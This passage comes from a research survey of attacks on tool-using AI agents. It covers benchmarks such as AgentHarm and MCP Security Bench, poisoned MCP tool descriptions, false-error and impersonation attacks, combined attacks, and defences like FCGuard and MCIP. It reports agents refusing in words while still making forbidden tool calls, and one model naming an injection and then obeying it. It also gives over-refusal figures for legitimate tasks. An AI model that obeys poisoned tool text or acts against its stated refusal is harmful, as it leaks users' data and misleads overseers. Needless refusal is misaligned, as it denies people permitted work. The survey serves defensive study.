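FCGuard stopped both attacks completely on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made little difference to the multi-step attack on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The results vary because FCGuard adds no separate check and relies on the model under attack to detect the attack. FCGuard's instruction lists typical disguises, including the kind the multi-step attack uses. An attacker who knew about FCGuard could choose a different disguise, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

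They measured the drawbacks on two models with two sets of legitimate tasks: 258 simple function calls, and 176 harmless tasks on sensitive subjects from AgentHarm, a test of malicious agent use.

| Model | Simple calls refused | With FCGuard | Sensitive but harmless tasks refused | With FCGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.4% | 10.2% | 22.7% |

GPT-5.4's average score on the sensitive tasks fell from 74 to 64 percent. A provider might accept that drop to stop both attacks, although refusing more than a fifth of legitimate requests would annoy many customers. GPT-4o's performance suffered less, but it gained very little protection. Liu and colleagues recommend combining a review of the whole exchange with enforcement outside the model.

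### Harmful text and harmful actions

Both studies measure harmful text. An attacker who gets malware instructions from a function call's argument has roughly what a successful chatbot jailbreak would provide and must still use it to cause harm, whereas an agent that sends threatening messages to a list of people has already caused harm. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude such actions from their claims, because an attacker would also need tools with the right permissions and a way around the application's safeguards.

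Testing for harmful actions also takes a different method from testing for harmful answers. A judge can assess a single answer by reading it, but a test of an agent has to check whether it completes several steps in the right order and uses what it learns from one in the next. A jailbreak might stop the model from refusing but also make it too incoherent to finish the task.

### AgentHarm: testing malicious requests

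Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) created a widely used test of this, *AgentHarm*. The team, mainly from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 110 malicious tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Variants with more or less detail bring the total to 440. Each task needs between two and eight tools, all of them simulated, so an agent can "send" an e-mail without anyone receiving it.

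In one task, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger and order a fake passport. The scoring program checks whether the agent called the search, web page and e-mail tools in that order, and whether it wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the e-mail requests the passport. An agent gets partial credit for completing some of the steps. The researchers measure refusals separately and check every message for them, because an agent sometimes refuses only after using several tools.

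Each malicious task has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. In the counterpart to the forged passport task, the agent has to find the consulate's website and report a lost passport. The counterparts show how well an agent performs when it has no reason to refuse. Other researchers can also use them to detect excessive refusals, as Liu and colleagues did.

The team tested fifteen models from 2023 and 2024, first with the plain request and then with a jailbreak originally written for chatbots and slightly adapted. These are the results for four of them:

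| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refused | Harm score, with jailbreak | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

Mistral Large 2 mostly complied with harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that safety training for chat may not fully carry over to agents, which is consistent with what Wu and colleagues found for function-call arguments.

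The agents also remained competent after the jailbreak. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9 percent, compared with 82 percent on the harmless counterparts. The gap was a little larger for GPT-4o, which scored 84.2 percent compared with 89.9 percent.

Forcing a tool call lowered refusals in most models even without a jailbreak. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that some providers may force the call by writing its beginning for the model, which then continues as if it had already agreed. This independently supports the second cause that Wu and colleagues give.

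Like FCGuard, a system prompt that encouraged refusals helped some models far more than others. With it, GPT-4o refused 89.4 percent of the jailbroken requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.0 percent, but Mistral Large 2 refused none. The researchers hadn't adapted their jailbreak to this defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

AgentHarm covers only English, and the user sends a single message with no follow-up. The simulated tools also make the tasks easier than real crimes. A high score therefore means that an agent is willing to help and can handle basic steps, but not necessarily that it can commit fraud from start to finish.

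### Refusals and over-refusals in Anthropic's recent models

Anthropic publishes the results of similar tests in its system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models. One test uses Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It consists of 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 that are sensitive but allowed, such as checking a website for security flaws. Anthropic runs each request ten times. A second test has 112 malicious tasks for agents that operate a computer, including surveillance and producing harmful content. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives these results:

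| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Without further safeguards, Mythos 5.1 therefore failed to refuse about one in ten malicious coding requests and one in seven malicious computer tasks. Opus 5 refused the fewest coding requests but the most computer tasks, so a model's refusal rate on one kind of work does not reliably predict its rate on the other.

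Small differences in the table mean little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gave that model a refusal rate of 89.0 percent on malicious coding requests, more than five points above its rate in the September card. Sonnet 5's success rate on permitted requests rose from 91.6 to 96.9 percent. Anthropic attributes such changes to updates of the test.

The July figure for Sonnet 5 shows the usual trade-off. According to Anthropic, the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The computer-use test has no counterpart with harmless tasks, so its refusal rates don't show whether a model would refuse those too.

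Over-refusal has almost disappeared from Anthropic's tests of ordinary chat, which use single questions and no tools. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34 percent in the Claude app. GPT-5.4 refused about a tenth of AgentHarm's harmless tasks even without FCGuard, which suggests that agents can be much more prone to over-refusal, although the two tests use different requests and different models.

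Long conversations remain a weakness for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set and was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to explanations that made a harmful request seem legitimate. The standard system prompt in the Claude app partly corrects this, but a malicious developer using the API has no reason to add a similar prompt.

Another test shows how much can depend on refusal. Anthropic has a model run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media for several weeks. To measure ability, it uses a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training. In the July card, Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the two scenarios, and Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. In September, Anthropic reported 29.5 and 28.5 for Mythos 5.1, close to the most the test can measure. The fully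 trained versions of both models refused the tasks. Anthropic considers it unproven that the model could run such a campaign against a real audience, because simulated targets may be easier to persuade than people.

Some safeguards now inspect tool calls as well as text. In Claude Code, a classifier can block potentially dangerous calls before they run, and by September this was part of the default mode. It is mainly meant to protect users from prompt injection. A developer building an agent directly on the API would need to add a comparable check, and an attacker wouldn't add one.

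Anthropic also restricts who can use its most capable models without certain safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are again the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. The September card's malicious-use tests left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the refusal rates measure the model's own behaviour and probably understate how many malicious requests the public version would stop.

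## What combining attacks adds, compared with text alone

A text-only attack is a jailbreak or prompt injection against a model that can only write answers. Many attacks through tools also consist of text, but tools change where that text comes from and what happens if the attack works.

| | Text-only attack | Attack through tools |
|---|---|---|
| When the model reads the text | When someone gives it the message or document | Before the task (descriptions), while it writes arguments (schemas), after a call (results) or in a later task (memory) |
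| Whose authority the text borrows | Usually the user's | The developer's, the user's or a trusted tool's |
| Who can see the text | The sender, or anyone who inspects the document | Often only the model, since many applications don't display full descriptions and results |
| How many sessions it reaches | Usually one | Every session in which the tool is connected, for all its users |
| What a success produces | Words | Actions, such as sending an e-mail or changing a file |

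### Differences of kind and of degree

The first four differences are mostly of degree. Text hidden on a web page could already be used to attack a chatbot long after someone wrote it, without the user seeing it. With agents, the delay can be longer. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, an injection can come hours or days before the action it triggers.

Attacks through tools can also reach more people with less effort than text alone. Thousands of people can copy a jailbreak from a website, but each of them has to paste it into a chat. Once a tool is connected, the agent reads its poisoned description without further effort from anyone, and the tool's publisher can rewrite that description later.

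Authority is harder to classify. *ChainWatch* (2026), which proposes a way to detect multi-step attacks, notes that models treat tool descriptions as trusted input when they plan. A stranger's text can therefore end up in the system prompt, where a chatbot's user can't normally write. This seems like a difference of kind, although Ye and colleagues found that role tags have little effect on how models represent who is speaking. How much the position helps an attacker probably depends on the model.

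Tool attacks have a different kind of outcome from text-only attacks, because a person can ignore a harmful answer but can't take back an e-mail that an agent has sent. Some tool attacks, such as the Postmark look-alike and the malicious hooks, don't need to mislead the model and have no text-only equivalent.

What counts as a successful attack may also differ. *ToolTweak* (2025), a study of attacks on tool selection, notes that a jailbreak succeeds as soon as it gets past the defences, whereas a selection attack has to influence the agent consistently across many requests. The publisher of a malicious tool therefore depends on its average success rate and can't simply keep the best of many attempts, as someone attempting a jailbreak can.

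### Refusing in words but not in actions

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models with 384 harmful requests each, presenting every request in three forms: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus the kind of pressure used in jailbreaks.

Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. For these models, adding a jailbreak had a smaller effect than the move to tools. It raised the rate from 52 to 66 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 29 to 35 percent for Mistral 7B, did not change it for two models, and slightly lowered it for Gemma 3 27B.

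However, the tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The researchers also didn't run the tool calls. Command R 7B called a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate doesn't mean it was careful.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models and found that a signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, usually by making the model call no tool at all.

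A model can refuse in its final answer and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested jailbreaks on six commercial and open models in settings such as finance and medicine. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call and then refused in its final answer in 21 percent of runs, compared with 2 to 8 percent for the other models. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 79 percent of the runs where it refused, compared with 7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A safety test that checks only the final answer would count all of these runs as refusals.

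Shaikh and Montaruli found that in 4 of the 10 test runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable, the model identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful tool call anyway.

### How MCP Security Bench works

Zhang and colleagues built MCP Security Bench to compare attacks on every part of a tool, alone and in combination. The benchmark's attacker runs a malicious MCP server and can plant text in files that legitimate tools read, but can't change the user's messages or the model.

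The researchers collected 304 working tools from a public MCP platform and wrote 65 user tasks in ten areas, such as travel, office work and academic search. They altered the names, descriptions, parameters or results of these tools to produce 405 attack tools. They then combined tasks, tools and attacker goals into 2,000 test cases and ran them on ten models.

The agents called real tools, and the researchers checked the effects, such as whether a file had changed or a program had stopped running. This test is stricter than MCPTox, which examined only the calls that a model wrote.

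The benchmark has twelve attack types, of which five are single attacks and seven are mixed. Imitating a tool's name, promoting a tool and redirecting the agent to another tool appear only in mixed attacks, because on their own they just get a tool called. The single attacks had these success rates:

| Single attack | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-broad parameter | 76.50% | 36.25% | 98.75% |
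| Result that impersonates the user | 45.69% | 0.33% | 91.80% |
| Result with a false error | 39.21% | 1.31% | 85.25% |
| Instruction in the description | 20.21% | 0.00% | 66.89% |
| Instruction in a file that an honest tool reads | 20.00% | 0.00% | 75.00% |

The average over all twelve types was 40.35 percent. By model, it ranged from 19.74 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.94 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

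### Reading the results

The highest figure, 76.50 percent, is the least alarming because the over-broad parameter was only for the name of the language model, which is hardly private. The figure is close to the rate at which agents used the tool at all, and doesn't show how often they give away private data. Agents completed the user's task in 75.75 percent of these cases, and the two rates were identical for eight of the ten models. Once an agent called the tool, it nearly always filled in the extra field, though it might do so less often if the field were for something more sensitive, such as a home address.

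The other averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool result that impersonated the user (0.33 percent) but followed instructions in tool descriptions 48.85 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini obeyed such results 91.80 percent of the time but followed instructions in descriptions only 2.62 percent of the time. GPT-5's results fit Invariant Labs' suggestion that models may give tool results less authority than descriptions, but GPT-4o-mini's don't. A developer who tests an agent against only one of these attacks could badly misjudge it, as the near-total failure of InjecAgent's injections in MCPTox also suggests.

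Like the MCPTox researchers, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. When they turned on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 8B, the share of user tasks completed rose from 51.15 to 64.97 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 47.23 to 57.08 percent. GPT-5 is an exception, since it completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 with a much lower attack success rate.

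The benchmark has several limits:

- All the models date from 2025 or earlier. In Shaikh and Montaruli's later study, GPT-5.5's attack success rate was 12.4 percent, though the attacks were different.
- The attacks were simple and used the same fixed wording against every model. An attacker who adapted the text might do better, while a developer could train a model to recognise these particular phrases.
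- There were only six attacker goals, some of them stand-ins for real harm. An attempt to gain remote access counted as successful if the agent wrote an access key into an ordinary test file, which by itself lets nobody in.
- The rates for instructions in retrieved files are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 20 cases per model.

### Whether MCP itself makes attacks easier

Zhang and colleagues say that MCP introduced impersonation and false-error attacks, and that these are more effective than older attacks. But any tool can return a false error, with or without MCP. Studies differ on whether MCP itself adds to the danger.

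*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) ran the same attacks on agents with MCP and agents with ordinary function calling, in 3,250 tests. Overall, 62.59 percent of attacks succeeded with MCP and 73.5 percent with function calling. By contrast, *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that success rates rise by 7 to 15 percentage points when attacks go through MCP. However, it compares its results with figures from earlier benchmarks, one of which is a safety score rather than an attack success rate.

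The largest gap appears in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 847 scenarios on three models from 2024. The average attack success rate was 53.7 percent with MCP and 26.4 percent without. The rate rose most for attacks that spread from one server to another, from 19.7 percent without MCP to 61.3 percent with it.

The studies may disagree partly because they let the attacker do different things. In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, an attacker could tamper with a function-calling agent's tools by intercepting its messages, but had to break into a server to do the same under MCP. An attacker who publishes the server, as in MCP Security Bench, doesn't have to break in. *Bridging AI and Software Security* also found MCP more vulnerable than function calling, at 68.28 percent, to attacks that target the model's reasoning rather than the software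 around it.

### Net resilient performance

An agent that never does anything is perfectly secure. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues combine security and usefulness into a single score called net resilient performance (NRP):

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

ASR is the attack success rate. PUA, or performance under attack, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while someone is attacking it. GPT-5 completed 84.33 percent of tasks and had an attack success rate of 37.17 percent, so its score was

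0.8433 × (1 − 0.3717) ≈ 0.53

This was the highest score of the ten models, even though four others had lower attack success rates. Llama 3.1 8B resisted far more attacks but completed only 34.10 percent of its tasks, so it scored about 27 percent.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), an earlier benchmark, used the same formula but with the share of tasks completed without an attack. Zhang and colleagues changed this because an attack can alter the task itself. For instance, an agent that isn't under attack never has to choose between an honest tool and a promoted malicious one.

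The score makes models easy to compare, but it treats very different agents as equal. An agent that completes every task and falls for half the attacks scores 50 percent. So does one that completes half its tasks and falls for none, though a bank would surely prefer the second. PUA and the attack success rate also average over different attacks. In four of the twelve attack types, the malicious tool never does its advertised job, so no agent could complete the task. Zhang and colleagues leave these types out of PUA but include them in the attack success rate.

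### The MCIP defence test

Zhang and colleagues used these measures to test MCIP, a defence that runs a small language model beside the agent. Its developers trained this model on dialogues containing risky behaviour so that it could detect dangerous tool use. Averaged over the ten models, the results were:

| | Without MCIP | With MCIP |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40.35% | 28.69% |
| User tasks completed | 56.50% | 48.91% |
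| Net resilient performance | 33.70% | 34.88% |

MCIP stopped more than a quarter of the successful attacks, but the agents also completed fewer tasks, so the combined score barely changed. It worked much better for some models than others. For Qwen3 8B, it halved the attack success rate and reduced task completion by less than three points. For GPT-5, the attack success rate fell by 4 points and task completion by 14, which lowered the combined score from 52.99 to 46.73 percent.

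If the defence removes an over-broad parameter that the tool requires, the call fails and the user gets no answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether a parameter suits the task and cleaning its value before passing it on.

### Do mixed attacks reinforce each other?

Zhang and colleagues report that the parts of a mixed attack strengthen each other. Their main example puts one instruction in a tool's description and another in a tool result that impersonates the user. The combination succeeded 56.07 percent of the time, compared with 20.21 percent for the description alone and 45.69 percent for the impersonation alone.

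But two attempts usually succeed more often than one, even if neither helps the other. If the parts work independently with success rates p and q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.2021 and q = 0.4569, this gives 56.7 percent, slightly more than the measured rate, so the average provides no evidence that the attacks reinforce each other.

Averages can hide differences, so the following table repeats the calculation for each model. The "expected" column is this report's own calculation from the published rates.

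| Model | Description alone | Impersonation alone | Expected if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 35.1% | 38.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 43.0% | 45.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 68.6% | 68.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.1% | 34.1% | 35.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
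| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 79.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 82.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| Average | 20.2% | 45.7% | 60.4% | 56.1% |

Five models were above the expected rate and five below, and the average was about four points below. For the five below, the mixed attack did worse than the better of its two parts. The drop was tiny for Claude 4 Sonnet, but for Llama 3.1 70B the second instruction roughly halved the success rate. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. The repetition may have made the attack easier to recognise or confused the weaker models.

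The expected average is higher here than in the first sum because models that resisted one attack were often vulnerable to the other. This gives an attacker a reason to combine the two even if neither makes the other more effective. Someone who publishes a tool doesn't know which model will read it, and a tool with both instructions could work on GPT-5 as well as GPT-4o-mini.

The other mixed attack of this form combined the description with a false error. It succeeded 52.9 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives an expected average of 51.9 percent. The individual models differed much more:

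- Llama 3.3 70B never followed the description alone and believed the false error 27 percent of the time, but it fell for the combination 66 percent of the time.
- GPT-4o-mini went from 3 and 65 percent separately to 95 percent together.
- Qwen3 8B fell from 67 percent with the false error alone to 22 percent with both.

The same test cases might be easy for both attacks, which would make the expected combined rate lower than if the attacks were independent. Either way, if the attacks don't affect each other, the combined rate must lie between the larger of the separate rates and their sum. For the first two models, it exceeds the sum by at least 28 points, so the attacks probably reinforced each other. In Qwen3 8B, they interfered. Combining attacks can therefore have an effect of its own, but its direction depends on the model.

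### When every step has to work

The remaining five mixed attacks succeeded less often than their harmful part did alone:

| Mixed attack | Success rate | Harmful part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name, then false error | 14.62% | 39.21% |
| Promotion, then false error | 30.38% | 39.21% |
| Promotion, then impersonation | 32.44% | 45.69% |
| Promotion, then over-broad parameter | 42.50% | 76.50% |
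| Redirection to a second tool, then over-broad parameter | 53.75% | 76.50% |

In these attacks, the agent first has to call the right malicious tool. If it picks the honest one, it never sees the false error. *Bridging AI and Software Security* expresses the success rate of such a chain as a product:

P(chain succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step k, given the steps before it)

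Adding a required step to an attack can't raise its chance of success and may lower it. If the steps are independent, an attack with three required steps that each work 80 percent of the time succeeds 51 percent of the time. Three independent chances of 30 percent each give the attacker a 66 percent chance overall when one success is enough. An instruction placed in both a tool's description and its result gives the attacker two chances, while an attack that promotes a tool and then returns a deceptive result needs both steps to work.

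Promotion may still help attackers. When Zhang and colleagues tested the harmful parts alone, the agent had no honest version of the tool to choose instead, so the malicious tool had no competition. They didn't test an unpromoted malicious tool next to an honest one, which would be the useful comparison. ToolHijacker, whose text had to succeed at both retrieval and selection, shows how much attackers can gain by working on each required step.

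Adding a step can also make an attack less effective. GPT-4o-mini filled in the over-broad parameter 95 percent of the time when it had no alternative tool, but only 5 percent of the time when the tool was promoted beside a legitimate one. Promotion itself can't be the cause, since attacks that combined a promoted tool with an impersonating result succeeded against the same model 53.75 percent of the time. The model probably preferred the simpler tool because it could see the extra parameter while choosing. That would fit Li, Qiao and Gao's finding that parameters influence selection more than any other part of the metadata.

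### Combinations in other studies

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* gives slightly more support to the idea that combined attacks reinforce each other. Its mixed attack combined an instruction in the user's own prompt, one in a tool's result and a false record in the agent's memory. Averaged over thirteen models, the three attacks succeeded 72.68, 27.55 and 7.92 percent of the time alone, and the mixed attack succeeded 84.30 percent of the time. The model-by-model calculation gives an expected average of 79.4 percent, and ten of the thirteen models were above their expected rate. But these are older models in a simulated environment, and most of the success came from tampering with the user's prompt, which the attacker in MCP Security Bench can't do.

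In Lee and colleagues' study of WebMCP, a combined attack succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a persuasive description alone. In a smaller experiment on individual fields, adding a false read-only label to the description raised the average success rate from 93 to 100 percent, but adding persuasive text to the parameters lowered it to 60 percent. That drop came entirely from Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate fell from 100 percent to zero. Each model's rate in that experiment is a multiple of 20 percent, so each may rest on as few as five runs.

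Text-only attacks can also reinforce each other. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) examined jailbreaks that place a harmful request in a fictional or technical setting. The researchers measured how much each setting weakened refusal inside a Llama model, then compared the effects of pairs of settings with what their separate effects predicted. Two pairs weakened refusal more than predicted across most of the strengths tested. They raised attack success by only 1.5 to 2 percentage points over the stronger setting alone, because the single settings already succeeded almost every time.

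## How vulnerable the agents of 2026 are

Most of the success rates so far come from models released in 2024 and 2025. For newer models, the main evidence is a large independent study from July 2026 and the tests developers publish with their own models. Attacks succeeded in nearly a quarter of runs in the study, but in fewer than one in a hundred attempts in several of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. Most of this gap comes from differences in the models and attacks tested.

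### The cross-framework study

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, presented their study at a security workshop in November 2026. In each run, they connected an agent to a legitimate MCP server, which offered five tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious one, which offered tools with poisoned text. The agent could read a folder containing a secret, and the user made a single harmless request.

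The researchers tested every combination of 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's API without a framework). Of these 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a clear result. A second complete run changed the overall success rate by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5 percent of the combinations had the same outcome both times. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

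The overall success rate of 22.9 percent conceals enormous differences between models:

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
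| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Attacks succeeded 2 times out of 465 against Fable 5 and 245 times out of 493 against Nova Pro. The average therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included, and is a poor guide to any particular agent's vulnerability.

A low rate can also come from failed tool calls. These attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 only 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent in MCPTox. MCPTox counted the calls that a model wrote, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli counted only those that the framework sent to a tool. They didn't measure how often each model completes an ordinary task, so a model that is bad at calling tools would look safe. The rates for R1 and Gemma 3 were also identical in nine of the setups, which would fit models that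 rarely made a working call.

Claude Opus 4.8 clearly recognised many attacks, issuing 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. The older Sonnet 4.5 refused explicitly in only 17 of the 453 runs in which it resisted. In the rest, it didn't follow the hidden instruction but gave no explicit refusal.

In four runs, Claude Sonnet 5 reported the injection and then made the tool call the attacker wanted anyway, so recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it. Four runs are too few to estimate how common this is, but an application that paused whenever the model reported an injection would have stopped all four attacks.

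### How many attacks stole the secret

In most of the 2,113 successful runs, the evidence was a call that served the attacker or contact with the researchers' recording server, with no proof that the secret got out. The server received the secret in only 255 runs, about 3 percent of all runs with a clear result.

This is a minimum, because the experiment couldn't record a theft in the 1,067 runs in which the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself. If all of those calls had contained the secret, the share would have been

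(255 + 1,067) ÷ 9,215 ≈ 0.143

A real attacker would therefore have obtained the secret in somewhere between about 3 and 14 percent of runs. In another 290 successes, the agent read a planted file but sent nothing out. The agent obeyed the attacker in these cases, but the user would have lost no data.

### What the frameworks contributed

The study mainly examined whether the framework protects the agent. None of the frameworks checks tool descriptions, so any protection comes from other features of their design.

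| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% |
| Nine others, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and OpenAI's API without a framework | 23.4–26.1% |
| smolagents | 34.4% |

The API without a framework had a rate of 25.3 percent, in the same range as the eight frameworks in its group. For most developers, the choice of framework makes little difference on average, but it can matter for a particular model. Across these nine setups, Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points, and the typical model's by about 10.

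Pydantic AI did better because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. Fourteen of the 45 attacks reused the name of a legitimate tool, and in 250 runs Pydantic AI stopped with an error before the model read anything. Without those runs, its success rate would be 123 out of 492, or 25 percent, which is no better than the rest. Rejecting duplicate names is still a useful protection, but it doesn't stop a poisoned tool with a unique name.

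Its advantage may also come partly from how the experiment was set up. With LangChain, LlamaIndex and three other frameworks, the connectors would have failed or dropped one of the tools when two had the same name, so the researchers wrote code that merged the two servers' tools and kept the malicious one. A developer who kept the legitimate tool instead might see fewer successful attacks.

AG2 has the lowest rate because the component that runs its tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request that an attack needed, so the recording server never logged any contact. The models still wrote the malicious calls. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as secure, because a different way of connecting the tools would let those calls through.

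In smolagents, the model calls tools by writing Python code, and it sees the tools' descriptions as comments in that code. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that safety training based on ordinary tool definitions doesn't carry over well to descriptions presented this way.

### Which attacks worked

Ordinary tool poisoning accounted for 1,460 of the 2,113 successes and worked 27.2 percent of the time. Success rates by class ranged from zero, for an instruction disguised with unusual Unicode characters, to 51.9 percent, for an attack on how a tool's parameters get their values. Each of these two rates comes from a single attack, run once for each pair of model and setup, so another attack of the same class could have a very different rate.

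Instructions written in Chinese or German and disguised as compliance rules succeeded 66.0 percent of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that safety training is weaker in languages other than English, but the apparent authority of a compliance rule may also have contributed. An English-only test could miss one of the most effective attacks in the study.

Every model received the same attacks, all built on published techniques. A model may have seen similar examples in training, so its low rate may partly reflect familiarity with them. The tests used only one user request per run, so they don't show what happens in a long conversation.

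### Five rejected reports

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, all of which rejected them:

- The maintainers of the official MCP software kit said that the host should protect users against changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls.
- LangChain rejected two reports. It said that its library is supposed to pass on exactly what a server supplies and is the wrong place for validation. It also said that the behaviour in the second report, in which the library skipped checks on the format of arguments, was intended.
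- Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, a framework related to AG2, because an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.
- deepset, the company behind Haystack, said that users should vet an MCP server like any other outside service. It promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

Each answer has some merit. A framework can't easily tell a malicious instruction from a legitimate one, since legitimate tool descriptions also contain instructions for the model. A library that silently altered descriptions could break working tools. And people don't expect a web browser to make every website trustworthy.

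Together, though, the answers leave users with little protection. The software kit's maintainers rely on the host to review calls, but the people reviewing them often can't see the poisoned description or the full arguments. Microsoft and deepset rely on the user to choose trustworthy servers, which doesn't help if a server changes after approval. Microsoft's own security guidance describes this case in the example of the finance department's invoices.

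A framework could also store a fingerprint of each approved description and alert the user when the text changes, which would not require judging whether the description is malicious. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that did this. They conclude that users currently depend on the model's training, which no provider guarantees and any update could alter.

### Longer tasks on real servers

Attacks may work differently when an agent has to complete many steps. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested this with 245 tasks on real MCP servers, in finance, navigation, code repositories, web browsing and web search. The benchmark adds one of 20 kinds of attack to each task. After every run, one program checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, and another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal.

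In one case, the user asked about shares in Johnson & Johnson, and a poisoned tool definition replaced the company's stock symbol with Tesla's. GPT-4o planned the task correctly but looked up Tesla. The user could easily miss this, because the agent used the right tool and returned a normal-looking answer.

The researchers tested thirteen models from 2024 and 2025. These are some of the results:

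| Model | User's task completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.4% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19.6% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 42.0% |

The models' results are much closer together than in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. One reason may be that some of the attacks are almost impossible for a model to detect. In about 12 percent of the tasks, the attacker has already broken into the user's application and can rewrite the request or forge an identity before the model sees anything. These attacks succeeded 82 percent of the time on average, and those that forged an identity succeeded every time against every model. An attacker who only publishes a tool can't carry out these attacks, and without them the average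 success rate would fall from 40 percent to roughly 34 percent.

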